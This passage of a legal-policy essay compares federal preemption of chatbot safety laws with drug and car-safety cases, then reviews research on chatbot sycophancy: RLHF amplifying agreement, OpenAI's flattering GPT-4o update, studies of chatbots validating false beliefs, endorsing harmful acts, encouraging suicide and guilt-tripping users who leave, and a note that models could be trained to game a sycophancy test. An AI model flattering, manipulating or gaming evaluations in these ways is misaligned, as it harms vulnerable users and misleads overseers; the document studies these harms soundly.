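In the warning cases, liability depended on whether the manufacturer had the power to change the product's label. An AI developer has more power over its product than Wyeth had, because the developer can change both what a chatbot tells users about itself and how it behaves. The table assumes a companion or general-purpose chatbot that the FDA does not regulate as a medical device.

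| Question | Brand-name drug maker | Generic drug maker | Chatbot developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it strengthen a warning without prior permission? | Yes, subject to later FDA review | No, except to match the brand | Yes |
| Can it make a major design change without permission? | No | No | Yes |
| Did a federal agency approve the warnings before sale? | Yes | Yes, based on the brand's label | No |
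| Does federal law prevent it from giving a stronger warning? | Only if the FDA would refuse it | Usually | No |

Suppose a company knows that its companion chatbot discourages users from telling their families about suicidal thoughts but does not change it. If a family sued, the company could not use the generic manufacturers' argument that federal law prevented it from fixing the problem. OpenAI and Character.AI both added restrictions after bereaved families sued them, and neither needed an agency's approval.

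A company that is free to change its model may still find that the change doesn't work. Wyeth only had to add a few words to a label, whereas retraining a chatbot to flatter users less could make it worse at something else. A jury might therefore find that no safer design was feasible, but that would be a defense to the injury claim and would not show a conflict with federal law. Similarly, a small firm that builds a companion app on another company's model may be as unable to alter that model as Mutual was to alter sulindac, but the obstacle is technical or contractual, so it doesn't support preemption.

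These chatbots differ from drugs because no agency approves their design or warnings. This helps injured users in court, since a developer cannot meet the *Albrecht* test unless an agency has refused the safeguard. But it also means that plaintiffs must find more of the evidence themselves. Drug companies must run trials before approval and must report serious, unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning about them. Levine could show the jury years of FDA correspondence and evidence of earlier amputations. Federal law has no comparable system for chatbots, and a family may begin a lawsuit with little more than one person's conversations.

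The FDA limits what goes on a drug label partly so that minor risks do not obscure serious ones. No agency has decided which chatbot warnings are worth giving, so a jury that faults a company for omitting an additional warning would have no such judgment to consult. Users might also ignore the additional warning.

Congress could block some state-law claims against chatbot companies, as federal law does for generic drug makers, without writing a preemption clause. If a federal law fixed the exact words of an AI notice and barred companies from adding to them, a user could not win a claim that the notice should also have warned about dependence. The same problem would arise if an agency let a company sell a therapy chatbot without its own trial, provided the chatbot always matched one already approved. Congress could avoid this by copying the rule that defeated Wyeth's defense and letting developers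 add a safeguard at once and seek the agency's approval afterward.

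## Car safety: when a federal minimum blocks a lawsuit

Carmakers can rarely use the generic drug maker's defense because federal safety standards are minimums, and a company is usually free to exceed them, such as by installing an airbag that no rule requires. In 2000 the Supreme Court nonetheless blocked a lawsuit against Honda over a missing airbag. Honda could have obeyed both federal and state law, but the Court thought the suit would obstruct federal regulators' goals. In 2011 the Court allowed a similar suit over a missing shoulder belt.

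### One rule for legislatures, another for juries

Under the Safety Act of 1966, once a federal standard is in effect, a state may have its own standard for "the same aspect of performance" only if it is identical to the federal one, according to the U.S. Code section *Relationship to other laws*. (A state may demand more of vehicles it buys for its own use.) Under the act's savings clause, however, complying with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law." A state legislature therefore cannot require a stronger seat belt than the federal standard does, but a jury can usually award damages to someone injured because their belt was too weak.

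However, the Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.*, the airbag case, that the savings clause leaves conflict preemption in place. A company can therefore still argue that a particular suit would defeat the federal standard's purpose.

Suppose Congress copied both provisions into an AI law, and an agency then required chatbots to remind minors every two hours that they are talking to software. Washington's hourly reminder requirement would be preempted because it was not identical to the federal rule. A family could still bring an ordinary tort claim, but it would probably lose any right to sue under the Washington statute for a missed hourly reminder, because the savings clause protects only common law liability.

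### The missing airbag

Alexis Geier was injured in a crash while driving a 1987 Honda Accord. She sued under District of Columbia law, arguing that Honda was negligent for not installing a driver's side airbag. The trial court ruled for Honda without a trial, according to *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company, Inc.* (2000).

Federal rules required manufacturers to equip some but not all of their 1987 cars with passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant. Airbags and automatic seat belts both qualified, but Geier's car had neither.

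The Department of Transportation had chosen this gradual approach after an earlier failure. It required ordinary seat belts in 1967, but many people did not buckle them. In 1972 it approved a device that stopped a car from starting until the occupant buckled up. The public disliked the device so much that Congress soon barred the department from accepting it as a way to meet the standard.

The department's 1984 rule at first applied to only 10% of each manufacturer's new cars. The department had considered requiring airbags in all cars but feared another backlash. It also worried that airbags could injure people sitting out of position, particularly children, and that owners might not pay to replace them. It allowed several systems because it hoped to learn which worked best and to encourage cheaper and safer ones.

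The Supreme Court held 5–4 that Geier's suit would obstruct this plan. The rule Geier wanted would have required manufacturers to install airbags to avoid liability, but the department had "deliberately sought variety." The federal government's lawyers also argued that such suits would interfere with its objectives. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, worried about judges "running amok" with a potentially boundless doctrine.

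### The missing shoulder belt

In 2002, another vehicle hit the Williamson family's 1993 Mazda minivan head on. Thanh Williamson died. She was sitting in a rear aisle seat that had only a lap belt. Delbert and Alexa Williamson, who wore lap-and-shoulder belts, survived. The family sued under California law, arguing that Mazda should have put a shoulder belt in Thanh's seat.

A 1989 version of the same federal standard required lap-and-shoulder belts in rear seats next to the doors. For rear middle and aisle seats, it let manufacturers choose between those belts and lap belts alone. The California courts dismissed the suit because a verdict for the family would take away that choice, much as a verdict for Geier would have. Several other courts had read *Geier* the same way.

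All eight justices who took part in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011) disagreed with the California courts. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote the Court's opinion in this case and in *Geier*, compared the department's reasons for offering each choice.

| Question | Airbags, 1984 rule | Shoulder belts in rear inner seats, 1989 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Did regulators expect public resistance? | Yes | No |
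| Did they fear that the device would injure people? | Yes, especially children | No |
| Did they want a mix of devices? | Yes | No |
| Was cost a reason for the choice? | Yes, among others | Yes, the main one |
| What did the government tell the Court? | The suit obstructed its objectives | The suit could proceed |
| What happened to the suit? | Blocked | Allowed |

The department had decided that requiring shoulder belts in the inner seats would not be worth the cost. Breyer wrote that many, perhaps most, safety rules involve some judgment about cost. If such a judgment alone blocked lawsuits, nearly every federal minimum would become a maximum, and the savings clause would preserve few lawsuits.

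### Applying the test

When a company argues that a lawsuit would take away a choice that a federal rule gave it, the two cases suggest three questions:

1. Would a verdict for the injured person effectively require one of the options and penalize the others? If not, the suit does not take away the choice.
2. Why did the agency offer the choice? Courts look at the rule's history, the agency's explanation when it issued the rule, and the government's current view.
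3. Did an important federal goal depend on companies remaining free to choose? If so, federal law blocks the suit. If the agency merely thought one option cost too much, the suit can go ahead.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, concurring in *Williamson*, called the link between the regulator's goal and the need to give manufacturers a choice "the linchpin." In her view, the company had to prove that link, so a rule that listed options without explanation would usually not block lawsuits.

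Justice Clarence Thomas would have let the Williamsons sue because the savings clause preserves such lawsuits. He accused the majority of relying on "psychoanalysis" of the regulators, since the text of the standard showed no difference between the two choices. He had a point about predictability, because a manufacturer choosing belts for a 1993 minivan could not tell from the standard alone whether its choice would protect it in court. An agency could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in the rule whether companies must remain free to choose.

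Courts give some weight to the government's current view, so each administration can influence these cases. But the Court noted that the department's position on seat belt suits had been consistent. An agency that first called its chatbot rule a minimum and later called it a ceiling would probably get less deference, as the FDA did in Levine's case.

### A federal rule with a choice of chatbot safeguards

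Suppose a federal agency requires every companion chatbot to have at least one of three safeguards for users who mention suicide. The chatbot can alert a contact the user named earlier, transfer the conversation to a trained person, or end the session and display a crisis number. A company picks the last option, and a user dies after its chatbot ends a conversation. His family argues that the company should have alerted his sister.

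The case would resemble *Geier* if the agency had explained that nobody yet knew which safeguard worked best, and that it wanted companies to try different ones so it could compare the results. A verdict requiring alerts would push companies toward one safeguard and undermine that comparison, so the family would probably lose. The argument for preemption would be even stronger if the agency also feared that mandatory alerts would stop users from confiding in a chatbot at all.

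If the agency had instead written that alerts were the best safeguard but that it didn't want to impose their cost on small companies, the case would resemble *Williamson*. The family could then sue, even though the rule listed the same options. To win, the family would still have to prove that the company was at fault and that an alert would probably have helped.

Some claims would survive under either explanation. If the chatbot displayed a disconnected phone number, a verdict would hold the company liable for building its chosen safeguard badly, but the company would still be free to choose any of the options. A claim that the chatbot had encouraged the suicide over the preceding weeks would also survive, because it would have little to do with the choice among crisis safeguards.

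An agency might want companies to experiment with chatbots because there is little evidence on what helps suicidal users. That purpose makes more sense if the agency collects the results. In the car case, the department expected its mix of restraints to produce better information. If a chatbot rule allowed variety but required no reporting, a company would have a weaker argument that lawsuits threatened an experiment.

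The Obernolte-Trahan draft on AI would preserve common law remedies, but *Geier* shows that such a clause may not be enough to protect injury suits. If Congress wants those suits to continue regardless of an agency's purposes, it should state that they can proceed even when they limit a choice the agency allowed.

### What standards and lawsuits did for car safety

The effects of federal standards and lawsuits are hard to separate because manufacturers face both at once. The history of rear seat belts gives better evidence for standards. In 1989 the department cited studies going back to 1968 that found rear lap belts reduced the risk of death and injury, and it expected shoulder belts to do more. Its rule then required shoulder belts in the rear outer seats of new vehicles, whereas a verdict against one manufacturer would not have bound the others.

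But the department declined to require rear shoulder belts in 1984 and left them optional for inner seats in 1989. It did not require them in all seats until 2007, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Court says Mazda can be sued over seat-belt death*. Thanh Williamson was wearing a lap belt when she died in a 1993 Mazda minivan. The belt met the federal standard, but her family could still sue over whether Mazda should have done more.

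Lawsuits may also have encouraged manufacturers to install rear shoulder belts before regulators required them. By 1989 companies were voluntarily putting the belts in more vehicles, and the cost was falling. Fear of liability could explain that, but companies could also have been responding to demand from buyers or expecting the department to act soon. The *Williamson* ruling cannot explain the 2007 requirement, because the ruling came four years later, and several courts were still blocking suits over lap belts in 2007. This sequence suggests that a federal standard can spread a known safeguard without help from such suits, although more liability might have spread it sooner.

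Federal regulators can also choose badly, as they did with the device that kept cars from starting, and they can be slow to require technology that already exists. Brooks (2026) told a House committee in January that carmakers were still pushing to delay a federal requirement for automatic emergency braking.

The American Trucking Associations says in *ATA Backs Bill to Preserve Universal Vehicle Safety Regs* (2026) that juries effectively impose equipment standards beyond the federal ones, which raises costs and makes it hard to plan purchases. The group doesn't estimate how much the verdicts cost or say whether the extra equipment saved lives. Its complaint is some evidence that lawsuits influence what companies install, but it comes from an industry that would benefit from limiting them.

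### The fight over automated vehicles

Congress has not enacted a general law on automated vehicles. The bills pending in late 2026 raise two preemption disputes. One is over whether a state can keep driverless vehicles off its roads, and the other is over whether a jury can require more than the federal standards require.

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, introduced by Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, mainly concerns the first dispute. A manufacturer would have to write a "safety case," a set of claims and evidence supporting its conclusion that the automated system poses no unreasonable risk. States could not then ban the vehicle's sale. They also could not require manufacturers to report crashes to them, but state agencies would have access to a federal database of crash reports. States would keep their traffic, insurance and generally applicable consumer protection laws, and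 the bill has a savings clause for common law liability.

No federal agency would have to approve the safety case before the vehicle went on sale, though the manufacturer would hand it over if the department asked. The safety case would be much weaker support for overriding a state ban than the review of the catheter in Riegel, because the company would be vouching for its own product.

A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* reports that every Democrat on the panel opposed it because they thought it would preempt state safety authority prematurely. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, had cosponsored the bill but withdrew her support and voted no, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). She still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law eventually.

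A narrower approach won far more support in May, when the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a large transportation bill with rules for driverless trucks and buses. According to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), a manufacturer would have to show that its vehicle was at least as safe as one with a human driver.

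Under the bill, the department could override a stricter state safety rule for these vehicles only if it decided that the rule had no safety benefit, was incompatible with federal rules, or unreasonably burdened interstate commerce. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* notes that regulators have rarely used this existing power. The bill would also make manufacturers of the most automated vehicles responsible for a human driver's duties on the road, without changing strict liability. That would help injured people, who might otherwise have no driver to sue.

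The second dispute is about the 1966 savings clause itself. In May, Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, offered an amendment to the transportation bill (2026) that would replace "does not exempt" with "exempts" and limit the exemption to liability "for failure to exceed such standard." Under that wording, the Williamsons would almost certainly have lost their suit, because Mazda had met the federal standard and the family argued that it should have done more. The amendment would still allow a claim that a particular belt was badly made.

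The trucking association says similar language went into the transportation bill. A separate bill, the *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026*, would also bar common law liability for failing to exceed federal standards. Senators Deb Fischer and Cynthia Lummis introduced it in August. Jay Obernolte cosponsored the House version two months after he released a draft AI bill that would preserve common law remedies. His two positions may be consistent, since chatbots lack the kind of detailed federal safety standards that cars already have.

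The liability bill could let manufacturers use a safety case as a defense against lawsuits. The SELF DRIVE Act requires the department to turn the safety case requirement into a federal standard by September 2027. If Congress passed both bills, a manufacturer might argue that completing its safety case met that standard and that nobody could sue it for failing to do more. The SELF DRIVE Act's own savings clause might not prevent this, because it refers to the requirement in the statute but not to the later standard.

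These bills are running out of time. The full House had not voted on the transportation bill when Davis (2026) argued in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the next Congress should abandon it. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee once his party takes over the House in January, wants to start from the existing bill. Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that in mid-November he showed little enthusiasm for calls for a different one.

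The department could displace some state standards without a new law. The administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Once a requirement took effect as a standard under the 1966 act, state standards on the same aspect of performance would have to match it. If the federal standard let manufacturers choose how a vehicle detects a stopped school bus, whether an injured child's family could sue a company for not using a different method could depend on why the department allowed the choice.

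## Whether state rules reach sycophancy

State law provides little protection against sycophancy, so preemption can remove little. Most state chatbot duties apply only at particular moments, whereas sycophancy comes from how a company trains its model and can affect any reply. Good experiments now show that sycophancy changes ordinary users' judgment, though usually not by much. The evidence linking it to delusions and deaths is far weaker, although those harms did more to prompt the laws.

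### How training on approval produces agreement

Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further on human preferences, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce more answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to favor answers that agree with them, the second model learns to give those answers higher scores.

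In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this training makes a chatbot endorse more false beliefs. In their idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's predicted score and β is how hard the developer pushes for high scores. It then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose a user writes that his neighbors are sending him coded messages through their porch light. The original model agrees half the time and corrects him the other half, and agreeing answers score one point higher. After training, the model agrees 73% of the time with β at 1 and 88% with β at 2. If the original model had agreed only 1% of the time, those figures would be about 3% and 7%. A modest bias in the ratings can therefore become a large one in the chatbot, mainly on questions where the original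 model gave mixed answers.

In computer experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in scores were common and shifted the model's behavior in every setup they considered. They also derived a correction that subtracts a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. The correction would not remove any sycophancy the model had before this stage of training.

The best-documented case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In its early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main training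 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and with the small group of users who tried it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch.

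An outside reviewer who relied on the same evaluations would probably have approved the update too. Review before sale is a weak safeguard against sycophancy unless it includes a test for it. User ratings are a poor substitute for such a test because users tend to like being agreed with.

### What one conversation can do

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The paper's 2025 version describes 2,000 posts from people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told these people they were not at fault in 51% of cases. When given statements about harmful acts, including deceitful and illegal ones, the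 models endorsed the behavior 47% of the time (Stanford University, 2026).

Those rates describe models from 2025. Developers have released many since, and the newer ones could be better or worse.

In one of the study's experiments, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some used a sycophantic version that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do. They rated themselves 25% more in the right than participants who used a non-sycophantic version, and they were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. In another experiment, where 804 people judged written scenarios, the effects on people's sense of being in the right and their willingness to repair the relationship were larger, at 62% and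 28%.

The results barely changed when Cheng and colleagues accounted for participants' personality, demographics and attitudes toward AI, so the problem does not seem confined to vulnerable people. The problem also appeared whether the answers sounded human or machinelike, which weakens the case for laws that rely on telling users they are talking to software.

Still, the experiments measured what people said they intended to do right after one conversation about a fairly minor conflict, and someone who feels vindicated at that point may still apologize a few days later.

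### What happens over several weeks

In longer trials, the effects last but stay small. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

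People generally preferred advice from friends and family to advice from AI, but on a seven-point scale, that preference was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70), but it did not spend less time with other people. When another 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to keep talking to the sycophantic one, and they were especially likely to say it understood them best.

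In the same project, a separate study of 1,099 people found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict any more than one with a neutral chatbot did. Together with Cheng's findings, this suggests that users come away thinking better of themselves but not necessarily worse of anyone else.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines "relationship-seeking" behavior, which is related to sycophancy and includes humor, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. The researchers made one model warmer or colder by altering its internal activity. 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 people had a single session.

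The warmer versions left users about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to users' psychological or social health. Users at first found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. A company that trains on immediate reactions may therefore overestimate how much people will like the result a month later. Users became most attached to moderately warm versions, so a rule against only the most extreme behavior could miss those versions.

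A third trial is harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less social with real people. But participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The study also had no group without a chatbot. People assigned personal topics became slightly less dependent than people who could talk about anything, which is surprising if intimate conversation is the main danger.

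Claims that AI companions are addictive also need some care. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks afterward, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

None of these trials could provide much evidence about severe harm. If a chatbot deepened a delusion in one user out of 10,000, a trial with 2,000 participants would probably include no such case. Researchers also have to step in when a participant seems to be in danger.

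### Evidence on people in distress

Researchers can study dangerous conversations without endangering anyone by having an AI system play the user. Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika this way in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They built nine personas with problems such as depression, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, had a clinical psychologist review them, and ran 25 high-risk scenarios, producing 1,674 exchanges.

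Replika's replies were harmful 15.2% of the time. The rate reached 62.5% when personas with eating disorders talked about compensating for what they had eaten. Many of the harmful replies mirrored the user or treated something unsafe as normal. Software that labels emotions in text classed about 60% of Replika's replies as curious or caring and almost none as disapproving. The 15.2% is not a rate for everyday use, because the scenarios were meant to provoke harmful replies and another language model judged which replies were harmful.

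In 2025, Moore and colleagues at Stanford tested some of the most popular chatbots as therapists. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a journal of psychiatry and law, reports that many of the models expressed stigma toward people with mental illness, and that their harmful advice included going along with delusions and facilitating suicidal thoughts. Stigma is close to the opposite of flattery, so a model that stopped flattering people would not necessarily be a safe therapist. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a cruder test in which a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy to ten chatbots, and several urged him to kill himself. One tester's conversations can't show how often this happens, but even one such reply is alarming.

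Clinical case reports come closest to showing severe harm, but they are the hardest evidence to generalize from. A 2025 report in a medical journal described bromism, or bromide poisoning, in a patient influenced by AI. The cause may have been ordinary bad information, which a chatbot can give without being sycophantic. In accounts of psychosis, obsessive chatbot use could worsen a delusion, but it could also be an early symptom of an illness that was already developing.

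Companies have much better data than anyone else because they can see the conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or self-harm and how often its replies met its own standards. Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) objects that OpenAI did not describe its method in detail or promise regular updates, and that OpenAI warned later figures might not be comparable. Without comparable figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the problem is shrinking.

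### What each state duty would change

A hypothetical 40-year-old man wrongly believes that his sister is stealing from him. He talks to a general-purpose chatbot for 20 minutes a night and never mentions suicide. The chatbot tells him that his suspicions make sense and that he is right to cut her off.

He already knows he is talking to AI, so a notice saying so gives him no new information. The participants in the trials above knew it too, and sycophancy still affected them. A reminder every three hours would never appear, because his sessions are too short. Even the heaviest user in Fang's trial averaged under 28 minutes a day. A crisis protocol would not be triggered, because he shows no signs of being suicidal. If he becomes suicidal months later, the chatbot will have to refer him to help, but by then he may no longer be speaking to his sister.

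The therapy laws don't help him either, because nobody offered him therapy. Washington's ban on manipulative engagement protects only minors. California's SB 243 and other companion laws may well cover his chatbot, but none of the duties described here would stop it from agreeing with him about his sister.

| State duty | Would it change a reply that validates a false belief? | Harm it could reduce |
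|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | No | Mistaking software for a person |
| Reminder every one to three hours | No | Very long sessions, if users act on it |
| Crisis protocol | Only if the reply concerns suicide or self-harm | Missed referrals and encouragement of self-harm |
| Ban on posing as a therapist | No | Trust based on a false credential |
| Ban on providing AI therapy | Only by keeping a therapy product off the market | Harm from untested therapy products |
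| Ban on manipulating minors | Sometimes | Guilt, flattery and isolation used to hold a child's attention |

The ban on manipulating minors comes closest to covering sycophancy, and it fits some behavior very well. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, an audit of six major companion apps found that five responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt, and that these tactics made people stay longer. Washington's law bars a chatbot from acting hurt when a child tries to leave. An investigator could check for this by repeatedly saying goodbye and reading the replies.

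The law fits plain agreement less well. It covers excessive praise *meant* to build attachment, whereas OpenAI described the sycophancy in its 2025 update as unintended. A company could make the same argument in Washington. A chatbot can also agree with users without praising them. One that calmly tells a 15-year-old "your reaction makes sense" may do more to convince her that her friends are against her than one that calls her brilliant. The state might answer that a company intends the result if it keeps such a model in service after learning what it does. The ban does not take effect until January 2027, so no court has applied it.

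Current state law therefore misses several harms almost entirely:

- an adult's false belief that a chatbot reinforces without any talk of suicide
- worse judgment in ordinary conflicts, which is the best-documented effect of sycophancy
- an adult's gradual dependence on a chatbot, if the sessions are short

A general duty not to sell defective or deceptive products might cover some sycophancy after someone is hurt. A state-required audit could also find it, but California's new audits are about children.

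### Whether reminders help or hurt

New York, California and Washington all require timed reminders that a chatbot is not human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that these reminders could do harm, and UW-Milwaukee summarizes their argument in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. People in relationships with chatbots generally know that their companion is not human and form strong attachments anyway. Some confide in a chatbot *because* it isn't human and won't judge or tease them, and confiding deepens the attachment.

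A reminder could also hurt a lonely user. Laestadius says that telling isolated people that their one source of support isn't human "may backfire by making them feel even more alone." Campos-Castillo further worries that users might think of suicide as a way to join the companion in its own reality. One young person who died by suicide had expressed that wish in a final message.

*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports contrary evidence on confiding. In an experiment, people shared more about themselves and felt more supported when they believed the chatbot was a person. A notice at the start that the chatbot is not human might therefore make some people more guarded, which is roughly what legislators want. Both findings may be right, since a new user deciding whether to open up is in a different position from someone who has talked to the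 same companion for a year.

Neither source reports a test of the reminders that states require. An opening notice still seems justified, because it is a small burden and a few users really are confused. The case for interrupting a long conversation is weaker, particularly because the statutes schedule reminders by elapsed time. A user three hours into a conversation gets the same message whether she is playing a word game or describing the worst night of her life. Laestadius thinks researchers need to find out when reminders should pause. A company could help by randomly varying the reminders' wording, within what the statutes allow, and publishing the results.

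Crisis referrals have a similar gap in evidence, which California's annual counts will only partly fill.

### The attorneys general's letter

State officials have addressed sycophancy more directly than state legislatures have. On December 9, 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Character.AI's developer and the maker of Replika, about "sycophantic" and "delusional" outputs (Attorneys General, 2025). The letter defines sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, and its examples (validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions) repeat OpenAI's description of the GPT-4o update almost word for word.

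The definition of a delusional output is much looser, covering anything "either false or likely to mislead the user," as well as humanlike outputs. By that definition, a chatbot that gets a train time wrong has produced a delusional output. Such vagueness is acceptable in a letter, but a statute worded this way would be nearly impossible to obey.

The attorneys general list nine kinds of harm that reports have linked to AI, starting with the deaths of a 76-year-old, a 35-year-old, two teenagers, and a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself. The reports are mostly press accounts and lawsuits, so they do not establish that AI caused the harm. But three of the five incidents involved adults, whom a federal exception limited to child safety would not cover.

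Gizmodo notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* that such letters have no legal force. Their influence comes from the laws behind them. For sycophancy, the attorneys general rely mainly on every business's duties to warn of risks, avoid selling defective products, and avoid unfair or deceptive practices. They also mention criminal law, licensing rules for mental health advice, and children's online safety statutes in Maryland and Vermont.

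The White House framework and the Obernolte-Trahan draft would both largely preserve generally applicable laws, so the legal theories that states now use against sycophancy are less exposed to preemption than SB 243 or New York's companion law. But the duties these theories impose are unspecific, so a company cannot look up how agreeable a chatbot may be before it counts as defective.

The letter made 16 demands and gave the companies until January 16, 2026, to commit to them, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Several closely follow proposals Georgetown Law had published a month earlier, such as recalling a chatbot whose sycophancy a company cannot control and separating safety decisions from revenue decisions. Others include tests before release, independent audits, public incident logs and direct notice to users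 who may have received harmful outputs.

One demand targets the cause of sycophancy by requiring companies to teach their sycophancy policies to the people who rate answers for them. This training could reduce the bias Shapira and colleagues describe, if that bias comes from hired raters. It would not affect the thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update, which came from ordinary users. Testing the finished model would catch sycophancy whatever its source. The demand for a permanent on-screen warning is less promising, for the same reasons that the AI notices are.

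### What a rule on sycophancy could require

Critics of California's AB 1064 objected that someone would have to decide what is true. A law against validating false beliefs would face the same objection. The objection is fair, because a state official has no way of knowing, for example, whether a user's sister is stealing from him.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* suggests a way around this. It discusses a suit in which an insurer alleges that ChatGPT told a woman her lawyer was gaslighting her, after which she fired her lawyers and filed dozens of court papers. The paper proposes a test that gives a chatbot the same facts twice and changes only what the user seems to want to hear. The chatbot fails if its conclusion or confidence shifts toward the user's wishes. The tester then changes a fact that should matter and checks that the answer changes. The tester repeats both checks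 over many trials and over whole conversations, because a chatbot can pass on one question but drift toward the user in a longer exchange.

In the sister's case, two simulated users would describe the same missing money, one hoping she is innocent and the other hoping she is guilty. The tester would not need to know what happened to the money. A chatbot that always disagreed with the user would also fail, so the test would not reward overcorrecting. Since the test favors no particular opinion, it might be easier to defend under *Chiles* than a rule about what a chatbot may tell people.

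A company could train its model to do well on the test without improving it elsewhere. Kindness also involves some responsiveness to what people want, and a grieving user may need comfort more than an even-handed assessment, so a rule would have to cover a chatbot's conclusions but not its tone. A state could start by requiring companies to run such tests and publish the results, without setting a passing score. Courts would still have to decide whether requiring disclosure was lawful.

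According to Stanford Law School, a United Nations scientific panel said in July 2026 that AI systems "rewarded for validation rather than accuracy or care remain largely ungoverned." That seems right for state chatbot statutes, so their defenders overstate their case if they say preemption would strip users of protection from sycophancy. Users would lose crisis referrals, notices and, in Washington, a ban on manipulating minors that partly overlaps with protection from sycophancy.

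The greater harm would come from preventing states from writing new rules. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked a sycophancy rule for ten years. Under the Obernolte-Trahan draft, a state would find it harder to defend a sycophancy rule as a regulation of deployment than to defend a suicide protocol on that ground, because sycophancy can affect every answer and a separate filter cannot easily remove it. The state rules most likely to reduce sycophancy are therefore among the most exposed to a ban on regulating development. Three years is also a long time given how quickly chatbots change. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year.

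## What federal agencies could do instead

If Congress preempted the state chatbot laws, the FDA and FTC could still act under their existing powers. The FDA can demand evidence before a company sells a chatbot, but only if the chatbot is a medical device. The FTC can pursue almost any company that deceives consumers or treats them unfairly, but it normally acts after the product is on sale.

### When a chatbot is a medical device

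Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for outside advisers, quotes the statute, which defines a device as a product "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions," or in their cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention. A breathing exercise is therefore not a device if it is sold to help people unwind, but it probably is one if it is sold as a treatment for panic disorder.

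Congress also excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA revised its guidance on these "general wellness" products in January 2026, but the guidance doesn't mention AI. According to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker published by an app company, a company can claim that its product helps people manage stress, but a claim that it helps treat an anxiety disorder takes the product outside the guidance.

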